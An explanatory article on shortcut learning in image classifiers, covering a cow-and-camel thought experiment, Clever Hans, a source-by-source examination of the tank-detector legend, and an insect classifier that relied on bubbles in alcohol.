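# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: the tank story, laboratory specimens and slides, and what such cases teach

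## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test misses it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", "pneumonia" or "healthy". Shortcut learning occurs when the program learns to choose labels using a property of the picture that its designers never meant it to use, such as the grass under a cow instead of the cow. Such a classifier can score very well as long as cows and grass keep appearing together. Researchers have documented cases in wildlife photographs, tissue slides, X-rays and pictures of skin. A story about a tank detector has also circulated, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

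### Training and the held-out test

A classifier learns its rule from labeled pictures instead of following one written by hand. Engineers collect the pictures, people label them, and a training program adjusts a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, and the network uses them to produce a guess for each picture. A formula called the loss function measures how far the guess is from the label, and the program changes the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the network has a rule that fits the labels. The process uses only the pictures and labels, and nothing in them specifies which property of a picture should produce its label.

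To find out how good the rule is, engineers use a held-out test: they set aside a random part of the collection before training and score the network on those pictures afterwards. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe the result as an estimate of the expected error on "a random future example". The estimate is sound if future pictures come from the same source as the collection, in the same mix, but often the source or the mix is different.

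A held-out test does catch overfitting, where the network memorises its training pictures. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks could fit their training pictures perfectly even after every label had been replaced with a random one. On held-out pictures, the failure of a network trained this way is obvious. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a test error of 90% on a problem with ten classes, which is no better than guessing.

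A shortcut leaves no such gap, because the grass is in the held-out pictures too.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose someone collects 1,000 pictures of cows and 1,000 of camels. In these pictures, 95% of the cows stand on grass and the rest on sand, while 95% of the camels stand on sand and the rest on grass. The collector holds out a random fifth of the pictures as a test set, which therefore contains about 200 cows, 190 of them on grass, and about 200 camels, 190 of them on sand.

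A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets about 380 of the 400 held-out pictures right, or 95%. Another rule goes by the animal's shape and gets one picture in twenty wrong, because some animals are blurred or far away, so it also scores 95%. The held-out score therefore can't show which rule the network has learned.

If the backgrounds are then reversed, with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule gets only 20 of the 400 pictures right, or 5%. The shape rule still gets 95%, provided its mistakes have nothing to do with the background. A network that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a score of 5% is strong evidence that a network has learned to use the background.

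In general, the background rule's score equals the share of test pictures with the "usual" background. A random split keeps that share the same as in training, so collecting two million pictures in the same way would only measure the 95% more precisely. If the shape rule made a few more mistakes and scored 93%, an engineer who chose between the two rules by their held-out test scores would choose the background rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models that scored alike on familiar data but behaved differently elsewhere, and concluded that without further assumptions, the score on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose between them.

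The percentages here are invented, and the example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). That paper cited *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which opens with real photographs of cows. A commercial labelling service, ClarifAI, returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included no cow. The demonstration involved no camels and no network trained on cows and camels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) retold the thought experiment as something that "is found" after training, and credited it to Beery and colleagues. The example still makes its point, but its history shows how such stories can change in retelling.

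Arjovsky and colleagues also identify the random split itself as a problem. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The popular version, MNIST, was carefully shuffled so that its training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. They write that such shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and it discards the information that would show which links hold from one source to the next.

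### The terms

A *cue* is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label. The *intended feature* is the property the designers wanted it to use, here the shape of the animal. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but not in the conditions of use. Arjovsky and colleagues use the term similarly, for correlations they do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past.

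Statisticians use "spurious correlation" in a slightly different sense, for a correlation that isn't causal and comes from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example where the two meanings differ. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet it will hold next year as well as it does now. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers with a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation for any of four reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not rely on it, or it did social harm.

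A *shortcut* is a decision rule in a model that scores well on the usual test but fails when an unintended cue no longer goes with the label. It differs from a spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws the same line, and also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the pictures were collected. The link between cows and grass is of the first kind, because cows do spend their time on grass. An example of the second kind would be a collection in which all the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures did not.

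*Dataset bias* is the broad term for a systematic difference between the images collected and those the classifier will be used on. A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both the image and the label. A hospital can be one, since its scanner affects how an X-ray looks and its mix of patients affects how often the label is "ill". Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself, which the survey discourages.

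### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

The current name and framing of the problem come from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They list terms under which people had already worked on it, among them dataset bias, covariate shift, the tank legend and the Clever Hans effect, and argue that these belong together. The name is still in use, and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (October 2026) cites them for it. Older names are also still used, as in an April 2026 study whose title begins *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

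Their scheme starts from all possible decision rules and narrows them down by testing. Most rules fail even on the training pictures. Of the rules that fit the training pictures, only some pass a held-out test, and overfitting drops out at this stage. Of the rules that pass the held-out test, only some go on working when the pictures differ systematically from the collection, and that is where shortcuts drop out. The intended solution passes everything. For the imaginary cows and camels, the scores would look like this:

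| Decision rule | Training pictures | Held-out test | Backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "cow" every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorise every training picture, guess on the rest | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go by the background | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Go by the animal's shape | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. Someone who wanted to sort landscapes would want the classifier to use the background and ignore the animals.

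In a toy experiment, they also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures that kept the arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it fell to random guessing, which showed that it had been using position. Position had matched the label in every training picture, so none of them counted against the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a convolutional network, which runs the same small filters over every part of the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

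### The horse that did sums

Long before neural networks, animal psychologists had the same problem with a horse. Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. The horse appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of deliberate trickery. Between 13 October and 29 November, Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran the tests that settled the question.

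In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he separated what the horse might know from what the people around it knew. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Pfungst then tested how the answer reached Hans. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

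The cue turned out to be a tiny movement. People bent forward a little to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and gave a slight upward jerk of the head when the right number came, which stopped it. They had no idea they were doing it. Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. He asked Hans for 3 plus 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen taps. (Retellings have drifted here too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* has Hans reading facial expressions, but Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back and still get the right answer.)

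An earlier round of 108 tests had used smaller blinders, and in 39 of the tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeked. He was right in 72% of those doubtful tests, and von Osten counted them as blind. On that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, and an observer could conclude that he didn't need to see the questioner.

### When to believe a report of a shortcut

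A credible report names the model and the dataset so that others can repeat the work, tests the model with the cue changed, and states how much accuracy drops. The test is needed because a correlation in the data doesn't establish that the model uses it. For example, a network can recognize cows by their legs even if 95% of the cow pictures show grass. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, explains in its problem statement that a trained model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations available to it, so finding them and testing whether the model relies on them are separate tasks.

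A drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation. When Beery and colleagues tested an animal classifier at camera sites it had not trained on, its error rose from 19% to 41%. This was measured on a named model and dataset, but a new site changes the lighting and camera angle as well as the background, so the background may not explain the whole increase. Their example of a cow on a beach has an obviously unusual setting and names the service tested, but a few photographs don't give an error rate. The star-and-moon network is a better example on all these counts because the researchers deliberately changed the position and published their code, though it is a toy example.

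Geirhos and colleagues tell another animal story, about rats that learned a maze with coloured walls and seemed to have remarkable colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. The story may well be true, but the paper gives no number of rats, no scores and no account of how the experimenters controlled for smell. Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient*, a public summary of the paper, repeats the story without giving its source.

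## The tank detector: the versions of the story and the evidence for it

Far more people have repeated the tank story than the rat story, and most tell it roughly as follows. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks hiding among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of trees with tanks behind them and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and locked the rest away. The network then classified all 100 of the remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon, a little suspicious, took new photographs, and on these the network did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that all the original tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

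The story could have happened. A rule based on brightness would get all 100 held-out photographs right, and it would score 50% on new ones in which half the tanks and half the empty woods were in the sun. The story is therefore a good illustration of a shortcut, but nobody has produced the network, the photographs, a report of the failure, or a person who was there when it was discovered.

In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman looked for a source for the story and concluded that someone had probably made it up to illustrate a common mistake. Gwern Branwen's web page *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty tellings and concludes that the episode "probably never happened".

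### How the tellings disagree

Both searches lead back to a 1992 article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. In their version, the tanks were in the sun and the empty woods were under cloud. Neil Fraser's web page *Neural Network Follies* (1998), which has most of the details of the usual version, puts the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in the sun. Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI, told the story in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview filmed in January 2011. In his version, one set of pictures came out a little darker because a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather.

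Branwen's collection has many more versions of the story. The table adds a 2002 computing lecture at Rice University, an essay by N. Katherine Hayles (2006), a statistics book by Gordon Rugg (2007) and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby (2012). The perceptron, mentioned in two rows, is an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began developing in 1957.

| Telling | Who and when | What the network had to tell apart | What it used | How the fault came out |
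|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus brothers, 1992 | The army, in the early days of the perceptron | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon, in the 1980s | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | The US military, in the 1991 Gulf War | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glamour shots against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
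| Hayles, 2006 | The army | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds | A third set showed both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine against winter on the steppes | A demonstration to the military went wrong |
| Minsky, 2011 | A US research institution, with a perceptron | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darkness of the film | The researchers found out a few hours later |
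| Whitby, 2012 | A research team | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning, none after lunch) | The network answered "tank" for one completely hidden behind a dune |

Some versions of the story don't show that the network learned a shortcut. In Andrew Ilachinski's version, from a 2001 book on cellular automata, the network classifies its training photographs correctly but does no better than chance on others. A network that had memorised its training set would do the same. The Dreyfus brothers and Fraser both include held-out photographs that the network classifies correctly. Without that step, there is no reason to blame the weather rather than ordinary overfitting.

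A story can be true even if its tellings disagree. People have garbled Clever Hans as well, but readers can check those versions against Pfungst's book. The tank story has no such book behind it, and the chain of citations is short. Royston Goodacre and two colleagues told the story in a 1994 chemistry paper, citing the BBC television programme *Horizon*, and Hugh Cartwright repeated it in nearly the same words in 2000. A computer architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur, first published in 2003, presents it as something the US military actually did. Fernando Pereira was more careful when he posted the story to an internet forum about computer risks in 1994. In his version, the network measured the average intensity of the pictures, and he asked whether anyone knew if the story was true.

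Kaufman found one of these changes between two texts published in the same year. The Dreyfus brothers' article introduces the tale as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* has almost the same passage, but without the words "the legend of". The book is a revision of one from 1972, and Branwen reports that the 1972 edition doesn't include the tank story.

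The story was certainly circulating before 1992. A BBC documentary series broadcast a similar account in November 1991, and one of Branwen's readers remembers hearing it from a lecturer in 1990. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, "with pigeons instead of neural nets". The last two accounts are memories written down decades later, and they are some evidence of how old the anecdote is but not of whether it is true.

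Branwen first argues from these versions that the story has the marks of an urban legend. People hear it in classes and at conferences, attribute it to some respected institution, add oddly specific details and repeat it even when they doubt it. That is fair, though a true story with a good punchline would spread in much the same way. The second argument, from citations, seems stronger. When a popular story has a real event behind it, a determined search usually turns up an obscure original that differs from the retellings but is still recognisable. Branwen's example is the claim that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected one graduate student to solve computer vision over a summer. The source is a 1955 proposal for ten people to spend two months trying to make a significant advance on one or more problems. No one has found a similar source for the tank detector's failure.

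Kaufman's reasons for doubt are more mixed. He noticed that even the earliest printed versions call the story a legend, although he thought at the time that the events could have been only five or ten years old when those versions appeared. He withdrew the point about dates in 2017, after a commenter showed him a 1964 paper on tank recognition. He also pointed out that the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and that nobody from such a project had come forward to say what had happened. But the army had classified the results of at least one such project, and somebody had come forward in 2013, though without confirming the failure.

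### Looking for tanks from the air

The 1964 paper is *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of the electronics company Philco. The US Army funded their design of a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Branwen, who read the paper, found that it matches the story in some ways, including the number of images. The paper doesn't mention any failure, or any later tests that could have exposed one. The photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude, in similar lighting, with no clouds in view.

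In the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks and statistical pattern recognition, Kanal wrote that the method "worked well enough in practice" for the army agency to classify the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. The promised funding then went to a group working on an optical method, and Kanal's team could not publish its classified results. Kanal was describing his own project nearly thirty years later, and the reports that could confirm his account are the ones the army classified. The agency may also have had reasons for secrecy other than the method's success. Still, his is a signed first-hand account, and no one has given one of the failure.

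The same group later explained how it thought such a machine should be tested, in *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening* (T. J. Harley, Kanal and Randall, 1968), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The machine they had in mind would sort through reconnaissance photographs and pass on only those that a human interpreter needed to see. Their typical photograph covers 1,000 by 1,000 feet at a resolution of one foot, so there are a million places to look for a target. At each place the machine has to try 60 orientations and 100 kinds of target, which makes six billion opportunities for a false alarm in every photograph.

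They wanted no more than one false alarm per 100 photographs. They estimated that even a detector that raised no false alarms for a single kind of target would have to be tested on 30,000 photographs before anyone could be confident that the whole system met that standard. They concluded with a warning that "90, 95, or even 99.9 percent correct recognition" in an experiment more often than not shows that a technique is unsuitable for the problem. They therefore seem unlikely to have given the Pentagon a machine because it classified 100 photographs correctly.

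However, the paper came out four years after the one that resembles the story, and following its rules wouldn't necessarily have exposed a shortcut. Harley and his co-authors required real-world imagery and test samples independent of those used in the design. But if all the tank photographs came from one sunny flight, the test photographs of tanks would be sunny too.

The system also differs from the network in most versions of the story. A target fitted in a window of 12 by 25 pixels, which the designers proposed to divide into 27 overlapping blocks. Each block would have its own small decision rule, and a second layer would combine the 27 answers. The designers calculated the weights directly from statistics of the sample pictures. They had a low opinion of "learning machines", which adjust their weights repeatedly, because with a fixed set of samples such a machine could at best match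 the result of a suitable direct calculation. Kanal's foreword nevertheless places the Philco design among the early layered networks, so it isn't unreasonable to call it a neural network.

### What an edge filter does to a sunny day

One detail of the Philco work bears directly on whether it could have failed in the way the story describes. Before any decision was made, the system put the photographs through a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel with a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. The simplest version adds up the four pixels around a given pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

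*L* = above + below + left + right − 4 × centre

On an even patch where every pixel has a brightness of 100, *L* is 400 − 400 = 0. If the left-hand neighbour is a darker 40, as it might be at the edge of a tank, *L* is 340 − 400 = −60. Adding 50 to every pixel makes the neighbours 150, 150, 150 and 90, and four times the centre becomes 600. The added brightness cancels out, so *L* is still 540 − 600 = −60. A classifier that receives only the values of *L* therefore has no information about the picture's average brightness.

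The Philco group used the filter partly for this reason. In a 1962 report that Branwen found, Harley, Kanal and three colleagues explain that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale" and also removes gradual changes across the picture, which were of little use for finding targets. If the 1964 system worked the same way, it could not simply have measured the total amount of light, as Minsky's perceptron did.

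Sunshine could still have affected it in other ways. Stronger light tends to multiply brightness rather than add to it. If every pixel in the example becomes one and a half times as bright, *L* goes from −60 to −90. The Philco system then reduced its pictures to black and white. With a cutoff of 75, say, the same edge would register in the brighter picture but not in the dimmer one. Sunshine also casts shadows, whose edges pass through the filter just as a tank's do. The filter is therefore strong evidence against Minsky's version but hardly any evidence against the Dreyfus brothers', in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without.

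The better defence of the Philco work is that the photographs seem to have had similar lighting to begin with. Branwen is cautious about this in the detailed discussion, calling the paper's description of the filter "somewhat opaque" and the lighting only "possibly controlled". But in the introduction to the same page, Branwen states that the researchers behind the story could not have had this problem because they had constructed their dataset correctly. That claim goes further than the evidence and assumes that the Philco researchers were the ones behind the story.

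### Whose talk did Fredkin hear?

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an imaging company in the early 1960s, said that the story came from him. He wrote this in February 2013 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story several times. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could be trained to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk, Fredkin objected from the audience that the field was obviously sunny in the picture with tanks and overcast in the one without. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

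In his email, Fredkin remembers seeing that the two pictures differed in brightness. He doesn't claim to have known that the network used the difference, and he reports no test that would have settled it. Even if his memory is perfect, the email records only a suspicion about the network. Branwen adds that Fredkin would probably have heard if anyone had confirmed the suspicion, since the field was small and he had made the criticism in public. That guess is reasonable because Fredkin knew a lot of people.

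Branwen then joins the two pieces. In this reconstruction, the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and nobody in the room could answer Fredkin's question. People who liked the point repeated it, and over time they came to describe the possible flaw as a real one. The researchers never published a rebuttal because their results were secret and their funding had ended. The story didn't explain how the flaw was discovered, so tellers supplied various explanations. One version eventually reached Hubert Dreyfus, whose writing spread it around the world.

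Kanal and Randall's paper, Kanal's foreword and Fredkin's email all exist. The link between them is a conjecture, but there is some circumstantial support for it that Branwen doesn't mention. The reference list of the 1968 paper in Agrawala's volume includes a talk by Kanal and Randall called *Target Detection in Aerial Photography*, given on 26 August 1964 at WESCON, an electronics convention. According to the GRID-Bulletin (1964), a magazine for engineers in California, that year's WESCON ran from 25 to 28 August in Los Angeles. So Kanal and Randall did present work on finding tanks in photographs, in the right city, about forty-eight and a half years before Fredkin's email. (Branwen guesses at a slightly earlier date, between 1960 and 1963.)

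Other details fit less well. Fredkin remembers a "random net" that had been trained. According to Nilsson's history of AI (2010), each middle-layer unit in Rosenblatt's perceptrons received its input from a randomly chosen subset of the pixels, which sounds much more like what Fredkin describes. The Philco units took input from neighbouring patches in a regular arrangement, and their designers opposed training by repeated adjustment. Fredkin also remembers two pictures of one field in obviously different weather, whereas Branwen describes a set of aerial photographs with similar lighting. Either Fredkin remembers a simplified version of the talk, or he attended a different one.

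Another possible source of the story is the Stanford Research Institute, where Nilsson worked. Between 1958 and 1967, its group built a series of neural networks called MINOS, funded mainly by the US Army Signal Corps. The main task was to recognise symbols on military maps, but the group also tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. The machines were based directly on Rosenblatt's, and he was a consultant.

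A third project appears in *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report that the US government released in 2005 with the contractor's name blacked out. In one experiment, a trainable program had to separate tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. It got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, for a weighted total of 84.3%, well below the perfect score in the story. For those figures to be consistent, about five in six of the test samples must have been tanks, so a program that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%.

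Branwen sets aside the possibility of another army project, arguing that tanks weren't a major interest of early neural network research and that other projects would have left reports. At least one other project did leave a report, and a published history mentions MINOS. These records don't show that the famous failure took place, but they mean that Kanal and Randall can't be identified as the source by elimination. It is plausible that Fredkin heard their talk, and that is probably the best guess available. Making it more than a guess would take a conference programme that records a comment from the floor, or a letter from someone else in the audience.

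### Minsky and the Bach chorales

In the same interview for Web of Stories, just before the tank story, Minsky tells another of the same kind. A friend in Italy had a perceptron that looked at sheet music and had learned to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that in a lower corner of each page one set had single whole notes, while the other, he thinks the students', usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron was using this difference.

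This account is better evidence than the tank story. Minsky says that he saw the pages and spotted the cue himself, and that the friend who ran the experiment then checked. He is unsure which corner it was (he says left, then corrects himself to right), but people easily forget such details. However, he names neither the friend nor the year, and the friend seems to have checked the pages but not the perceptron. Covering the corner of each page and running the perceptron again would have shown whether it needed the notes there.

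When Minsky moves on to the tanks, he is no longer part of the story. He says it happened at "one of our research institutions", to people he doesn't name. In 2017, Tom White recalled a version that Minsky was telling in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, in which the results were supposed to be classified. That agrees with what Kanal wrote about the Philco reports, but a legend of this sort would also be expected to include a secret military project.

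The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and near-harms from AI systems, lists the tank story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". It files Branwen's page under that entry as a report, although the page says the incident probably never happened. Any count of the database's entries therefore includes this doubtful case.

### Would a modern network do it?

Whatever happened in the 1960s, people now tell the story as a warning about current networks. Branwen thinks the kind of network in use around 2017 could still learn to classify pictures by their average brightness, but would be considerably less likely to do so than a perceptron, because of how engineers now prepare pictures and train networks.

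The first is that programs commonly standardise the brightness of pictures before training. This removes the brightness cue if the program subtracts each picture's own average, because dark and bright pictures then have the same average. It doesn't remove the cue if the program subtracts a single average for the whole collection, because every picture shifts by the same amount and the dark ones stay darker.

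Engineers also train networks on copies of each picture that they have flipped, cropped, recoloured, lightened or darkened. Training on the same tank at several brightnesses makes brightness less useful for classification, but the changes have to be large enough. If each tank picture has an average brightness of 170 on a scale from 0 to 255, and each forest picture 90, then changing the brightness by up to 20 either way gives ranges of 150 to 190 for the tank pictures and 70 to 110 for the forest pictures. A cutoff at 130 will still separate them perfectly.

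The third reason is pretraining. An engineer with a few hundred pictures usually takes a network already trained on a huge and varied collection and adjusts it for the new task (fine-tuning), rather than training one from scratch. Such a network already responds to edges, textures and the shapes of objects. Branwen argues that fine-tuning is unlikely to discard all of this in favor of brightness, and cites a 2017 demonstration by Henderson and Rothe. They covered parts of a picture of a tank and found that hiding the treads affected how VGG-16, a standard pretrained network, classified it, but hiding the sky did not.

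But that network had not been fine-tuned on biased pictures, so the demonstration doesn't show what would happen to one that had. Another of Branwen's examples suggests that pretraining isn't always enough. Gidi Shperber reported in 2017 that, in a competition to identify fish photographed on fishing boats, a pretrained network seemed to solve the problem almost immediately but then failed on the competition's validation pictures. The kind of fish could be predicted from the boat. A boat is a far richer cue than brightness because it has many edges and textures, and a network that has learned to recognise objects is well equipped to recognise boats.

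In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI tested the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had pretrained on pictures and their captions. They then ranked 30 of the training pictures by the model's confidence that each showed a tank. All the tanks were at one end of the ranking and all the forests were at the other.

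To imitate the Pentagon's test, Leask and colleagues gave the model a second collection of similar pictures, without labels, in which brightness was less closely correlated with the presence of tanks. They picked 30 of these at random and sorted them in the same way. Tanks and forests were now mixed, and the half that the model rated more tank-like contained more pictures without a tank than with one. They concluded that the model had learned to rely on brightness and was missing tanks in darker pictures.

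This is the closest there is to a real tank detector that failed as in the story, and it counts against the idea that pretraining alone prevents the problem. It leaves Branwen's other reasons largely untested. Leask and colleagues don't report how they standardised the pictures or whether they trained on altered copies. Branwen also argued that convolutional networks, with their small filters, have a built-in preference for edges. The version of CLIP that Leask and colleagues used was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and doesn't have those filters in the same form.

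The post also doesn't give the number of training pictures or the accuracy for either collection, only the two displays of 30. The first display came from the training set, so it doesn't reproduce the step in which the network passes a held-out test. Nobody tried changing only the brightness of a picture. Pictures of tanks on bright days probably differ from pictures of dark forests in other ways, such as how much open ground or sky they show, and the model may have been using some of those differences. Lightening the forests and darkening the tanks, then running the model again, would have separated the effect of brightness from the effect of the other differences.

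Leask and colleagues also wanted to show off the company's method for finding alternative explanations of the same labels. The method produced a second classifier, and they looked at the unlabelled pictures on which it and the first disagreed most. According to the post, which again gives no figure, the second classifier sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly. A reader who asked for technical details, saying it was otherwise hard to know what to take from the post, was promised a paper and pointed to a sign-up page for testers.

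The researchers had also chosen their pictures so that the model would go wrong. Branwen never denied that this was possible, but questioned whether it would happen by accident and go unnoticed in a project with ordinary checks. An insect classifier in Branwen's collection is a more useful example for that question. Thomas Dietterich's group trained it in good faith, and it turned out to be relying on bubbles in the images.

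## The insect classifier that read bubbles in alcohol

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described this failure in a short account that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. His group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens had already been identified and were kept in vials, in boxes sorted by class. Dietterich hired students to photograph them, and the students naturally did one box, and therefore one class, at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, where bubbles formed that differed from day to day.

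The classifier trained on these photographs was surprisingly good. Then the group looked at a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. According to Dietterich, it showed that the classifier relied on bubble patterns rather than the insects. He was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)", a reference to the tank story.

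This is much better evidence than anything behind the tank story. Dietterich gives the account under his own name, the mistake happened in his own project, and admitting it doesn't flatter him. He was also an unlikely person to make such a mistake. In an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalls editing the field's main journal and publishing a paper in 2000 on statistical tests for comparing classifiers. He then began working with ecologists because he wanted his research to have more practical effect, which led to the insect projects.

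### The project behind the account

Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by counting the mayfly, stonefly and caddisfly larvae in it, and telling the species apart takes years of practice. The Oregon State project tried to automate this work. Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes the apparatus for stoneflies. An operator dropped a specimen into alcohol, and a pump moved it along a plastic tube to a microscope, where a side jet turned it until the camera had a good view of its back. The pump and jet could easily have put bubbles in the photographs.

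The number of classes fits too. The same web page mentions 50 taxa (species or groups of related species) of the three kinds of larva. The slides for a January 2011 talk, Oregon State University's *Boosted Evidence Trees for Object Recognition with Applications to Arthropod Biodiversity Studies*, list a set of 52 as a next step. The finished collection, EPT54, had 10,173 images of 3,394 specimens from 54 taxa. Dietterich was almost certainly writing about this collection.

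However, the classifier in the group's published EPT54 result doesn't seem to have relied on bubbles. It got 74.3% of the images right, whereas one with a reliable bubble cue for every class should have come close to 100%. The project's software also cut each insect out of its background before classifying it, which would have removed most of the bubbles. The classifier in Dietterich's account was therefore probably a different one, perhaps trained on the uncut photographs.

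The project's earlier work shows how such a fault could get past careful researchers. In 2010, Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues reported in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* that their system correctly identified 94.5% of 3,826 images of nine kinds of stonefly. They also gave 26 students and faculty members 50 labelled pictures of two similar stoneflies to study, then asked them to sort 50 more. The people averaged 78.6%, while the system got more than 90% right for both insects, even though it was choosing among nine kinds. The researchers suggested that the system was combining many small visual patterns and that people could find only a few of them.

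That may well be right, but a classifier that relied on the bubbles present that day could also beat people who were looking at the insects, and the test would not have ruled this out. The researchers took four or five pictures of each specimen and kept them all in the same part of the data, so no insect appeared in both training and testing. But they divided the specimens at random, so if they had photographed one species per session, every test picture would have had training pictures from the same session. Their description of the photography doesn't give the order of the species or mention bubbles.

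There are two reasons to think this classifier was mostly using the insects. The software removed the background here as well, and the highest score, 98.2%, was for *Yoraperla*, which has an unusual body shape. Nothing in the paper suggests that the nine-stonefly result was wrong.

Dietterich's account doesn't include a date, an accuracy figure, the type of model or the name of a paper. It also reports no test in which anyone changed the bubbles, so the claim that the classifier ignored the specimens rests on the saliency map. A map can show that the bubbles mattered, but it is weaker evidence that the insects didn't matter at all.

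Someone could still run a related test on the project's 29-taxon collection. Oregon State University offers 4,842 images from it for download, both in their original form and with the insects cut out. A researcher could blank out the insect in each original and train a classifier on what was left. If the classifier did clearly better than always naming the most common taxon, the backgrounds would contain information about the class. The test would show whether the project's way of taking photographs created a shortcut, but not what Dietterich's classifier did.

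### What a bubble reader would score

Suppose that the students photographed each of the 54 classes in a separate session, taking 100 photographs per class, or 5,400 in all, and that the bubbles in each session were distinctive enough to identify it. An engineer holds out a random fifth of the photographs, or 1,080, with about 20 from each session. A classifier that uses only the bubbles can match every held-out photograph to its session. Because each session contains a single class, the classifier gets all 1,080 right.

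The students then photograph another 1,080 specimens, 20 from each of the 54 classes, in random order. The bubbles no longer indicate the class, so a guess based on them has a 1 in 54 chance, or 1.9%, of being right. The classifier should get about 20 of the 1,080 right.

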